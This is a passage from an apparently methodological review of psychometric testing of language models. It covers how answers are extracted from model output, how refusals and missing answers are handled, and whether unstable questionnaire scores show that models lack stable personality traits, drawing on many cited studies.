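Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for all ten of their models through the OpenRouter gateway. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 accept only their default of 1.0, and the developer's documentation for Kimi K2.5 also lists a fixed temperature. Because OpenRouter does not report the temperature it applied, Marks and Vollberg cannot say at what temperature these three models ran. They acknowledge that this may have contributed to the differences between models.

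In Meehl's scheme, this is a problem with the conditions, meaning the premise that the researcher did what the report describes. A careful experimenter can normally vouch for that premise, but here only the provider can.

The effect of an unknown temperature depends on the comparison. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the only models that Marks and Vollberg ran in every condition, are both in the uncertain group. If each model kept the same temperature throughout, comparing its results between conditions is still fair. Differences between either model and Gemini 3 Flash may partly reflect different temperatures. In the persona test, an unknown but constant temperature likewise affects both personas, although it can still change the size of the gap between them or produce a tie.

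Repeated runs also assume that the model stays the same, but OpenRouter can send requests for one model name to different servers, or to copies that store the weights at different precision. Marks and Vollberg say that they cannot guarantee exact reproduction for this reason.

Rerunning the study later may not be possible either. Marks and Vollberg lost access to their only base model before the main data collection and had to report earlier results from a slightly different prompt. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently eight hosted models listed the parts of a prompt, and the provider withdrew four of the models within ten weeks. If a persona test fails on a model that is then withdrawn, and someone later suspects the temperature caused the failure, nobody can repeat the test at another setting. Stored outputs help only if the researcher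 made enough runs to estimate the distribution of answers, and one greedy answer per persona is not enough.

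## Rules for reading an answer out of the model's output

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, groups the usual rules for extracting answers into three families. A program can read the answer from token probabilities, restrict what the model can write, or let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards.

Suppose that a model with the outgoing persona gets the item "Is talkative", and that its most probable first token is "As", the start of a sentence. Five common methods could then give these results (the outputs are invented):

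| Method | What the program receives | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | "As" 0.55, "I" 0.20, "3" 0.12, "4" 0.06, "5" 0.05, "2" 0.01, "1" 0.01 | 3 |
| Restricted choice | {"answer_option": "4"} | 4 |
| Restricted choice after reasoning | {"reasoning": "Outgoing people enjoy conversation.", "answer_option": "5"} | 5 |
| Stated distribution | 1: 0.02, 2: 0.05, 3: 0.13, 4: 0.40, 5: 0.40 | 4.11 (mean) |
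| Free text, classified afterwards | "As someone who loves company, I'll talk to anyone." | 5 |

Every row uses the same persona and item, but the recorded answers differ by up to two points. Part of this spread can come from the prompt, since most of these methods need their own formatting instructions.

### First-token probabilities

A researcher who reads the first token assumes that the model would begin its reply with the answer. In the example, 75 percent of the probability lies on tokens that are not answer options, and the model would begin its reply with the recorded 3 about one time in eight.

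Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested the assumption that the option with the highest first-token probability is the one the model chooses in its written reply. They asked six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options shuffled. The two choices differed in 66.2 percent of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. Many mismatches were refusals, but a considerable share were not. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

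An example in the prompt can make the first-token answer differ from the written answer. For the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method picked C about 85 percent of the time when the prompt showed a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", and 32 percent of the time when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

The two methods can also measure different things. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0 percent from its text and 34.9 percent from its first tokens. But it refused every question in the "moral scenario" part, so its text scored nothing there, while the first-token method still returned an option. The choice of method depends on whether a researcher wants to measure what the model knows or what it will tell a user.

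Researchers have since looked for ways to repair the method. One way is to write the start of the reply for the model, such as "My answer is", and read the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) found that the most probable token was then a valid option letter on 97 to 100 percent of questions in two models, but on 54 to 77 percent in a third. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds up the probabilities of different spellings of an answer and excludes conditions in which the permitted answers hold less than 30 percent of the probability. The example item, at 25 percent, would fail this check.

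Another option is to score whole replies. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* profiles models by the probabilities they assign to full responses to realistic scenarios, each labelled with a trait, and argues that these measurements change less than self-reports do when the prompt changes slightly. Wang and colleagues tested only the first token, so their mismatch rates are not evidence against this method.

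### Restricted choice

Restricted choice, also called constrained decoding, lets the model write only a permitted answer. Before each token, the program sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the rest. If the valid tokens have total probability α, rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 1/α, which is about 1.1 when α is 0.90 and 50 when α is 0.02.

Researchers who use this method assume that the most probable answer after rescaling is the one the model would have given. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion becomes large when α is small at many steps. Another error can occur when answers are longer than one token. Suppose the permitted answers are "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly". The model starts with "agree" with probability 0.4 and with "disagree" with probability 0.3. After "agree" it writes "strongly"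 only 10 percent of the time, because it usually continues "with this statement", but after "disagree" it writes "strongly" 50 percent of the time. The full answer "agree strongly" therefore has probability 0.04, and "disagree strongly" has probability 0.15. A program that picks the most probable valid token at each step starts with "agree" and then has to write "strongly", so it records the less probable answer.

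*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, with the same prompt, format and reasoning, restricting the final answer generally improves it, because the restriction moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. That argument concerns tasks in which one valid answer is correct. On a questionnaire, "I have no view on this" may be the reply that best represents the model, and the restriction rules it out.

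Before restricted output became common, researchers worded their prompts to make models choose an answer. The Political Compass Test consists of 62 political propositions, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies of models on this test had prompted them to pick an answer. Without such a prompt, the most compliant of their ten models gave a valid answer 75.8 percent of the time, and four gave none. Of the 100 invalid replies they examined, 95 said that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were refusals.

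Forcing an answer worked unevenly across models. It raised GPT-3.5's rate of valid answers to at least 80.6 percent but barely affected GPT-4's. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction but not one that added "or I will lose my job".

Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write short texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-sided shift suggests a bias towards agreeing in multiple choice, towards disagreeing in free text, or both, but the comparison cannot show which answers better represent the model.

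### Restricted choice after reasoning

In this variant, the program requires a reasoning field before the answer field. A researcher who uses it assumes that the reasoning doesn't change the respondent's answer. In the example, the model writes that outgoing people enjoy conversation and then picks 5. That reasoning is an inference about a type of person, and it may remove the uncertainty that made 3 or 4 probable.

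*Beyond Averages* (2026) compared simulated consumer choices with human ones and found that prompting for explicit reasoning made the simulated distributions match the human ones less closely, across model families and sizes. One possible cause is that reasoning pushes each simulated person towards a stereotype.

### A distribution stated by the model

A researcher can also ask the model to write down a probability for every answer. This assumes that the model can report a distribution and that everyone agrees on what the distribution describes. A stated 0.40 for "5" could mean that 40 percent of outgoing people would answer 5, or that the model is 40 percent sure this particular outgoing person would. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) treats these as different quantities and argues that only data can show whether they correspond.

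Asking a model to state the distribution of answers often matches human data better than sampling its answers repeatedly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found this for most general-purpose models on its nine tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a reason. An instruction-tuned model returned 42 in 78 percent of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Such a model can also describe a 70/30 split between two answers correctly and still give the same answer nearly every time. Asking for the whole distribution in one call cut the gap to human survey results by more than half.

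A model can correctly state how outgoing people answer a trait test without taking on a persona, because this only requires knowledge about outgoing people. A persona test that relies on such statements could therefore succeed without the model answering as a persona. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares stated distributions with token probabilities for the same opinion questions and counts how often the two disagree on the most likely answer.

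Separate distributions for each item also omit how answers to different items are related. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group would agree with "Is talkative" and half with "Is outgoing, sociable". The share who agree with both could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Cronbach's alpha depends on this overlap, so the separate distributions are not enough to calculate it.

### Free text and the judge

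Free text restricts the respondent least, but researchers have to convert it into a number. A simple program can do this by searching for patterns such as a digit or an option name. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of string matching assigned only 55 percent of replies to the right option. A Mistral model assigned 35 percent correctly without examples and 72 percent with four. After training on 80 hand-labelled replies it reached 96 percent, and after 1,000 it reached 99 percent.

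Pattern matching works well when models follow the format. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 outputs per model by hand and found that its pattern extracted at least 98 percent of answers correctly for every model. But even a rule with a low error rate can bias a comparison between personas if its errors fall mainly on one of them, as with the chatty, outgoing respondent whose "3 out of 5" was read as a 5.

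A judge model like Larsen's can classify the text instead. It has its own template, option order and decoding settings, so it adds its own auxiliary assumptions. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether a text agreed with a proposition, disagreed or did neither, and its labels matched human ones in 99 percent of cases for Mistral and 100 percent for GPT-3.5. Choosing between 4 and 5 for "I'll talk to anyone" is harder, and people may not agree on it either. A judge may also respond to the persona, for example by rating the opening phrase "As an outgoing person" instead of what the reply says about talking.

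*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much a scoring rule can change a finding. The study scored 60,112 responses from six models on safety tests. Replacing the judge with a keyword rule for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Separately, a faulty search pattern produced a false gap of 48 percentage points, which Gringras found by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

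In another experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, scores were 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 4.8 higher on a test of social bias, and 9.2 lower on MMLU. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open ones, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and don't show that the model itself became more or less sycophantic.

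### Refusals and missing answers

A model may decline an item, write that the item does not apply to an AI, return nothing, or produce text that the rule cannot convert into an answer. Dropping these cases is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the rest.

Suppose the shy persona's answers to the extraversion items, after flipping the reverse-keyed ones, would be 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3. The three 1s are for "Is reserved", "Tends to be quiet" and "Is sometimes shy, inhibited". If the model declines those three because it treats them as requests for self-criticism, the result depends on how the missing answers are handled. The outgoing persona scores 4.38, as in the earlier example.

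| Treatment of the three items | Shy persona's score | Gap to the outgoing persona |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers them | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| The code drops them | 2.60 | 1.78 |
| The code fills in the midpoint, 3 | 2.75 | 1.63 |

A prediction that the gap will be between 2.0 and 2.5 comes true in the first row and fails in the other two.

Models' missing answers are not random. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded every survey question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people most often left unanswered, which asked about their position on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The remaining questions therefore underrepresent sensitive topics. Models also differ in how often they fail to answer. Weeber and colleagues found far more invalid responses from base models than from instruction-tuned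 ones and, unexpectedly, the most from their largest model, Llama-70B.

Even a low overall rate of missing numeric answers can exclude most models from the analysis of a particular questionnaire. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, about 4.5 percent of 216,450 records had no numeric answer. The analysis kept only models that had answered every item of a questionnaire, which left two of the 50 models for the COPE, a questionnaire about coping with stress.

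Retrying until the model gives a valid answer reduces the number of missing answers but hides how often the model refuses. Shao and colleagues allowed five attempts per item, scored the first valid answer, and averaged the items that had one. They report the rate of missing answers separately, but that rate doesn't count refusals followed by a valid answer. If a model refused 60 percent of the time on each independent attempt, it would leave only about 8 percent of items unanswered.

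*GYROval* also excludes refusals, but repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that item. If both versions support the same conclusion, it does not depend on the choice between them. When a test has right answers, researchers can instead count unreadable replies as incorrect, as Gringras did with multiple-choice questions. This doesn't work for questionnaires because they have no incorrect answers.

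Even identifying a refusal requires a rule. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in generated text, flags responses that contain phrases such as "I can't" or have fewer than 50 characters, and adds a manual check. On a questionnaire, the length rule would discard every answer that is just "5", and the phrase rule would discard "I can't stop talking", a good answer for an outgoing persona.

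Some tests offer the model a way to decline. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 31 models multiple-choice questions that penalized wrong answers but not abstaining. Strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+ often did. Kreutner and colleagues' software can remove the "Don't know" option to test its influence. They report that removing it left the answers to 73 percent of questions fully unchanged for Llama-3.3-70B and 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

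### Eight methods and 32 million simulated answers

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these rules. It used eight methods to generate 32 million answers to four surveys from ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters (two Qwen models are counted twice, with and without reasoning). Three surveys asked about voting in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth, a US survey from 2021, asked seven questions about social and cultural change on five-point scales. Each prompt described a real respondent, and the researchers compared the model's answer with that person's.

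Their accuracy measure is the macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each answer option equal weight, however rare it is. The table shows the average change in F1 when another method replaces first-token probabilities. The last column gives Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here it measures how well the answers of the 32B to 70B models agreed when the options appeared as full text or with index labels, in the original or reversed order.

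| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Kappa, 32B–70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted to the options | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Token after "My answer is" | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.02 | 0.74 |
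| Restricted choice after reasoning | +0.14 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Stated distribution | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.01 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then one option | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.04 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then a distribution | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.69 |

Restricted choice gained the most on all three vote questions. Part of this gain reflects compliance with the answer format, because Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong and the probability methods produced more of them. On the five-point attitude questions, the closest of the four to a personality questionnaire, restricted choice gained only 0.015, which was not statistically significant. A researcher who runs the Big Five Inventory therefore can't assume the improvement seen for votes will carry over.

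The kappas matter more for the persona test because they do not depend on the human answers. The same large models look unstable across formats under first-token reading (0.27) and fairly stable under restricted choice (0.74). In the smallest models, restricted choice was not more stable, with a kappa of 0.18 compared with 0.34 for first-token reading. Ahnert and colleagues also left out results with more than 10 percent invalid answers, so the figures only describe cases in which the method mostly produced valid answers.

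F1 measures agreement with human respondents. The system prompt told the model that it was a political scientist predicting a response, and a political scientist can predict a stranger's vote without sharing the stranger's politics. A high F1 is therefore evidence that the model can predict people's answers from facts about them, but not of any trait of the model. Ahnert and colleagues write that it remains to be shown whether their results hold when researchers use closed questions to study the model.

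### When a rigid rule looks like an unstable model

The rule for reading answers may make a stable model look unstable, in which case some reported prompt sensitivity comes from the rule. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options. The alternative method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

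On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the rigid method. The standard deviation was 0.28 under that method and 0.005 under the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results. Rigid rules can also work if they are carefully designed. On MATH, a rule that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent was about as stable as the judge.

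A model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change, as the repeated runs of Llama 3 8B also showed. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86 percent of the questions had the same verdict under every template. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52 percent did.

Only part of this result carries over to questionnaires. A judge can recognize that "I'd say strongly agree" and "5" are the same answer, which should remove some false instability. But Hua and colleagues' judge could compare each reply with the correct answer. An item like "Is talkative" has no correct answer, so a questionnaire judge has to decide where the reply falls on the scale. Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, whereas a switch from 2 to 4 changes an extraversion score.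 A researcher who sees an accuracy of 0.25 on four-option questions can tell that something is broken, because guessing would give the same result, but can't tell this from an extraversion score of 3.0.

Schwager and colleagues measured their prompt artifacts from token probabilities, so a more forgiving rule might have produced smaller ones. However, there is evidence that response bias does not come from the reading rule. Meyer and colleagues ran their open models under ten conditions that varied the reading rule (restricted text or token probabilities), the option order and whether earlier items stayed in the prompt. In every condition, the models' answers looked consistent on scales whose items were all keyed in the same direction, and much less so on scales with many reverse-keyed items. Across questionnaires, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at −0.83 to −0.95.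 Both rules confine the model to the listed options, though, so the experiment does not show how the models would have answered in their own words.

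## When unstable scores count against the trait itself

Better extraction rules and balanced option orders remove some, but not all, of the instability in models' scores. One conclusion is that if a new template can change a model's result from extravert to introvert, the model has no underlying personality for the questionnaire to measure. Two studies from 2023 made versions of this argument, one stronger than the other.

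### From unstable scores to no personality

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave 300 personality items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models, using one prompt template from each of three earlier studies. One template had lettered options, one had numbered options, and the third asked only for a number from 1 to 5. They also ran each template with its scale reversed. For each model, they made 30 comparisons between prompts. Scores differed significantly in 29 of these for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama 2 models. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 with the third template.

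Their argument has four steps:

1. If the test measures a trait of the model, equivalent prompts produce the same score, apart from chance.
2. The three templates are equivalent.
3. The scores differ by more than chance.
4. Therefore the test does not measure a trait of the model.

Gupta and colleagues more or less stop there. They say their results cast doubt on earlier claims that models have a personality, but they advise against using the tests and call for better measures. To conclude that the model has no personality, a researcher must also assume that the test would have detected one. Unstable scores make that assumption hard to accept, just as we wouldn't trust a bathroom scale that showed a new weight whenever someone moved it to another tile.

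ChatGPT's scores on the other traits suggest that the harness was at least partly to blame. With letters, all five averages lay between 3.72 and 4.57, including neuroticism. With the bare number, all five lay between 2.47 and 2.68. A pull towards part of the scale could lower all five together, which would be strange for five separate traits. Reversing the bare-number scale also nearly mirrored the averages, so the two scores for each trait add up to about 6. Two simple explanations, neither related to personality, are that ChatGPT picked much the same numbers whatever they stood for, or that its answers kept their meaning but the scoring failed to convert them.

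In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires and varied the prompts. Just adding a space after the prompt's final colon cut Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100 percent to zero. Other changes reversed the meaning of the statement, so a consistent model should have reversed its answer. Of the 15 models that usually gave valid answers, 10 reversed their answers about as often as chance or less.

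Only FLAN-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 0.6, a threshold chosen by inspection, on all four consistency checks. Shu and colleagues conclude that most models' answers do not fit any latent persona attribute, which is a claim about the models as well as the test. But a model that agrees with both a statement and its negation may have failed to understand the negation, a weakness other researchers had already documented. If so, the model could not take the test, and its answers don't show whether it has the trait.

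### Would a better test find the trait?

If scores are unstable because the questionnaire is flawed, a better questionnaire should produce steadier scores. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. In one, a user who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options suit an extravert and two do not.

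The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over eight models.

| Change | Big Five Inventory | Yes-or-no test from Anthropic | Situation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction template | 37.2 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| Option order | 62.0 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
| Paraphrased item | 22.9 | 27.1 | 24.5 |

Models refused 54 percent of the inventory's items in open-ended answers, but only 3 percent of the situation questions, so the questionnaire was part of the problem. But the situation test was no steadier than the inventory under paraphrasing. The yes-or-no test asks models to describe themselves, as the inventory does, and it was about as steady overall as the situation test. Some of the gain in stability over the inventory may therefore come from having fewer answers to choose from.

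Tosato and colleagues tested another possible fault, that questionnaires written for people ask about experiences a model does not have. They rewrote such items, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the new items varied as much as before when the order of the questions changed. The researchers conclude that models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that human-centred content is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. The rating scale could still be a cause, since the rewritten items kept the same five-point scale and template.

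### What the claim about the trait predicts

Researchers usually treat stability under rewording as an auxiliary assumption about the template, but whether they are right depends on what they claim about the construct.

If a researcher claims that extraversion is a stable disposition of a model, as psychologists say it is of a person, the theory itself predicts that the score will stay about the same under a new template. If it doesn't, that counts against the theory, provided that the wordings are equivalent and the extraction rule works. People seem to meet this standard. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which reversing the scale left people's personality scores unchanged.

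When Sandhan and colleagues changed the order of the questions, the profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. So the claim that a model has a trait can fail for one model and hold for another.

The prediction also needs a tolerance, because with enough items even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Tosato and colleagues found standard deviations above 0.3 points per item in the largest open models. At 0.3 points per item, the standard deviation of an eight-item extraversion score is about 0.11 points (0.3/√8) if the items vary independently and 0.3 points if they all move together. Either would barely affect a comparison of two personas that should differ by two points, but 0.3 could reverse the ranking of two similar models.

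A researcher might instead claim only that a persona answers in character in a given situation, in which case some changes in the score are expected. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 60-item questionnaire to four models and two agent systems (programs that wrap a model in further instructions and tools). They told the respondent, for example, that it was in a bar or had just divorced. The divorce scenario lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism score by 11.6, on a scale with a maximum of 60.

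These shifts are not prompt artifacts, since the prompt told the model to consider its situation. They count against a trait that should stay stable when circumstances change, because life events change people's traits only slightly. It is unclear how much more strongly models react than people. Yu and colleagues describe the effects as much larger in models, but for two of the four models the average coefficients for life events (0.07 to 0.14) are close to the human ones (0.05 to 0.11).

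Under the persona claim, a shift in scores can be an artifact only if the prompt edit that caused it changes neither the person nor the situation. Replacing "Answer:" with "Response:" changes neither, but adding that the person has lost a job changes the situation. An instruction that mentions a "psychological evaluation" is a borderline case.

A third option is to say that the trait has no fixed level. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) finds that models' scores are unstable over repeated tests and proposes that their traits are dynamic distributions. Lee and colleagues similarly define personality as an enduring pattern of behavior. Their test paired each description of an extraverted tendency with five situations, and the models' choices split three to two for 53 percent of the descriptions. Random choices would split that way 62.5 percent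 of the time. But a moderately extraverted person might choose company in about half of all situations, so the split does not show that the trait is missing.

A theory of shifting traits risks fitting any set of scores. To be testable, it has to predict which feature of the distribution stays the same. That feature could be the average over a new set of situations, or it could be rank order, which *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured by having models play a population of characters in conversations on different topics. If a funeral makes both the outgoing and the shy persona quieter, the outgoing one should still score higher. By this measure, every model tested was less stable than people.

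### Three bearers of the trait

The phrase "the model's extraversion" can refer to three things, and each predicts stability under different changes.

| Bearer | The claim | Changes that should not matter | Changes that may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Training left a tendency that appears under any prompt | Wording, option order, persona, new conversation | Further training |
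| The default assistant | The character that answers when nobody assigns another has a stable profile | Wording, option order, new conversation | A persona instruction |
| A prompted persona | The described person answers in character | Wording that keeps the person and the situation the same, option order | A different person or situation |

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a view that separates the model, as a possible bearer of traits, from the many characters it can simulate. On this view, training gives the helpful assistant a privileged place among those characters.

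The claim about the trained model requires the most evidence, and questionnaire scores provide little. When Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be high or low in extraversion, it scored 52.5 and 20.9, a difference of about two-thirds of the possible range, even though the weights were the same. One of the agent systems, AutoGen, also ran on GPT-4o-mini. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, compared with about 2 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

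Some tendencies carry over between conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared 11 models' behavior across separate sessions. Implicit bias carried over almost perfectly, honesty partly, and sycophancy not at all. The Big Five questionnaire predicted none of these behaviors. This failure is weak evidence against a trait, because even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors.

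Evidence from inside a model also suggests that personas share some internal structure. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) changed the internal activity associated with one concept and recorded the side effects on the model's other judgments. The internal arrangement of a persona's own concepts best predicted its side effects, with correlations of 0.59 for a liberal persona and 0.74 for a conservative one. The opposite persona's arrangement still predicted them, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.57. So a persona changes how the model arranges concepts internally, not just its answers, but much of that arrangement stays the same.

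There is better evidence for traits in the default assistant. Yu and colleagues ran five neutral trials per system and found that scores varied very little. Three of the six systems scored about 46 to 50 on openness and conscientiousness and 28 to 33 on neuroticism. Random answers would give about 36 on every trait, so these three systems were not answering almost uniformly, as base models did on shuffled census questions. But the neutral trials all used one basic template, and randomizing the order of the options can hide position bias in the total scores.

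Shao and colleagues tested whether the default profiles are distinctive. A classifier trained on other runs correctly identified which of nine models had produced the answers about 81 to 83 percent of the time. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was still correct 73 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The models therefore differ persistently, but not necessarily in personality, since the pattern of unanswered items alone identified the model 67 to 78 percent of the time.

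A default self-report can also be wrong about the assistant. In *Stable Personas*, models without a persona scored themselves 14.7 out of 36 on a questionnaire about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Other models read accounts of a workday that these models had written and gave them only 2.2.

For prompted personas, the same study found that the persona explained 92.3 percent of the variation in self-reports and the prompt format only 0.5 percent. Schwager and colleagues found nearly the reverse for the wording of prompts, and the choice of personas may explain much of the contrast. The personas with low and high ADHD scored 1.2 and 29.0 on average, so almost any other source of variation looks small beside the difference between them. The moderate persona scored 21.1 when the prompt described it in words such as frequency adverbs, but 15.1 when the prompt gave ratings on a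 seven-point scale, which is barely different from the score with no persona. Either the format distorted the answers or the two prompts described different people.

Inconsistent answers can even be part of the character a model is playing. Tosato and colleagues found that a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia answered less consistently than the default assistant, and a Buddhist monk persona more consistently. A researcher who demanded equal consistency from all personas would be assuming that the people they represent are equally consistent.

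### Why repeating one prompt cannot settle the question

The score from a single run can be written as

X = T + W + E

where T is the contribution of the trait, W the contribution of the particular prompt and E the chance variation between runs. Averaging many runs of one prompt removes E but leaves T + W. Gupta and colleagues ran ChatGPT at a temperature of 0.01, so repeating the lettered template would have given about 4.57 again and again, and repeating the bare-number template about 2.47.

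*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* shows that repeatable scores can be far from correct. It based personas on five published cases with known scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire. In 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs produced the same answer. Yet all six models overstated the severity, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average on a 0-to-6 scale. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models gave that persona 4.08 to 5.37.

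Even stability across templates is not enough to show that a model has a trait. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles and tested them with three templates adapted from the 2023 study of ChatGPT and Llama 2. Training reduced the variability of the answers by 15 to 33 percent. But of the 32 possible profiles of high and low traits, the trained models reproduced at most two correctly. Guessing would get one right on average, and an untrained model got three.

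A researcher therefore has to vary each part of the harness separately, keeping the model and persona fixed. In the table below, a score is stable if changing the harness moves it much less than the claimed difference. For example, if two personas should differ by at least 2.0 points, a score that shifts by 0.1 is stable and one that shifts by 1.5 is not.

| Wording | Option order | Extraction rule | What follows for the trait | What follows for the test |
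|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Stable | The claim has passed a test it could have failed, provided that the score does change when the persona or the meaning of the item changes. | These three parts show no fault. Validity is still open. |
| Unstable | Stable | Stable | If the wordings are equivalent, this counts against a disposition of the trained model or the default assistant. It counts against a persona only if the person and the situation stayed the same. | Scores from different wordings are not comparable. |
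| Stable | Unstable | Stable | Little, because a pull towards a position or label can explain it. | The orders have to be balanced across personas. |
| Stable | Stable | Unstable | Little until someone rules out scoring errors. After that, the claim has to specify whether it concerns option probabilities or written answers. | Someone has to compare the recorded answers with the raw output. |
| Stable | Unstable | Unstable | The trait remains untested. | The answer format is the likely fault, and questions about situations or free text may work better. |
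| Unstable | Only one of these two is unstable | | Nothing yet, because the unstable part may cause the sensitivity to wording. | The researcher should repair that part and then vary the wording again. |
| Unstable | Unstable | Unstable | The claim that these answers express a stable disposition fails for this model. A claim about its behavior elsewhere remains untested. | The questionnaire gives no usable score for this model. |

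## Failed ability tests and the demands of the task

Unlike an extraversion questionnaire, a test of reasoning or grammar has right answers, so a model can fail it. Such a failure can have several causes. A model that gets an analogy wrong may be unable to reason by analogy, or it may have failed at something else the test required.

Linguists and psychologists deal with this by separating competence from performance, a distinction associated with Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf think people who test language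 models look almost exclusively for success without competence.

Developmental psychologists often see children fail tests of abilities they have. A child may fail because of a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, the child may misunderstand the question, forget part of it, or be unable to hold back a tempting response. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would not detect that they understand it.

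A test can become more difficult without adding a demand on another ability. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still in the arithmetic. Turning the same sums into word problems adds a demand on reading.

### Four abilities, each tested in two ways

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would hurt the performance of weaker models more, as they do with younger children. The alternative was that a weak model would do equally badly in every format. They tested four abilities, each in a high-demand and a low-demand format.

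| Ability | Items | High demands | Low demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Grids of digits with one entry missing | Write the missing entry | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
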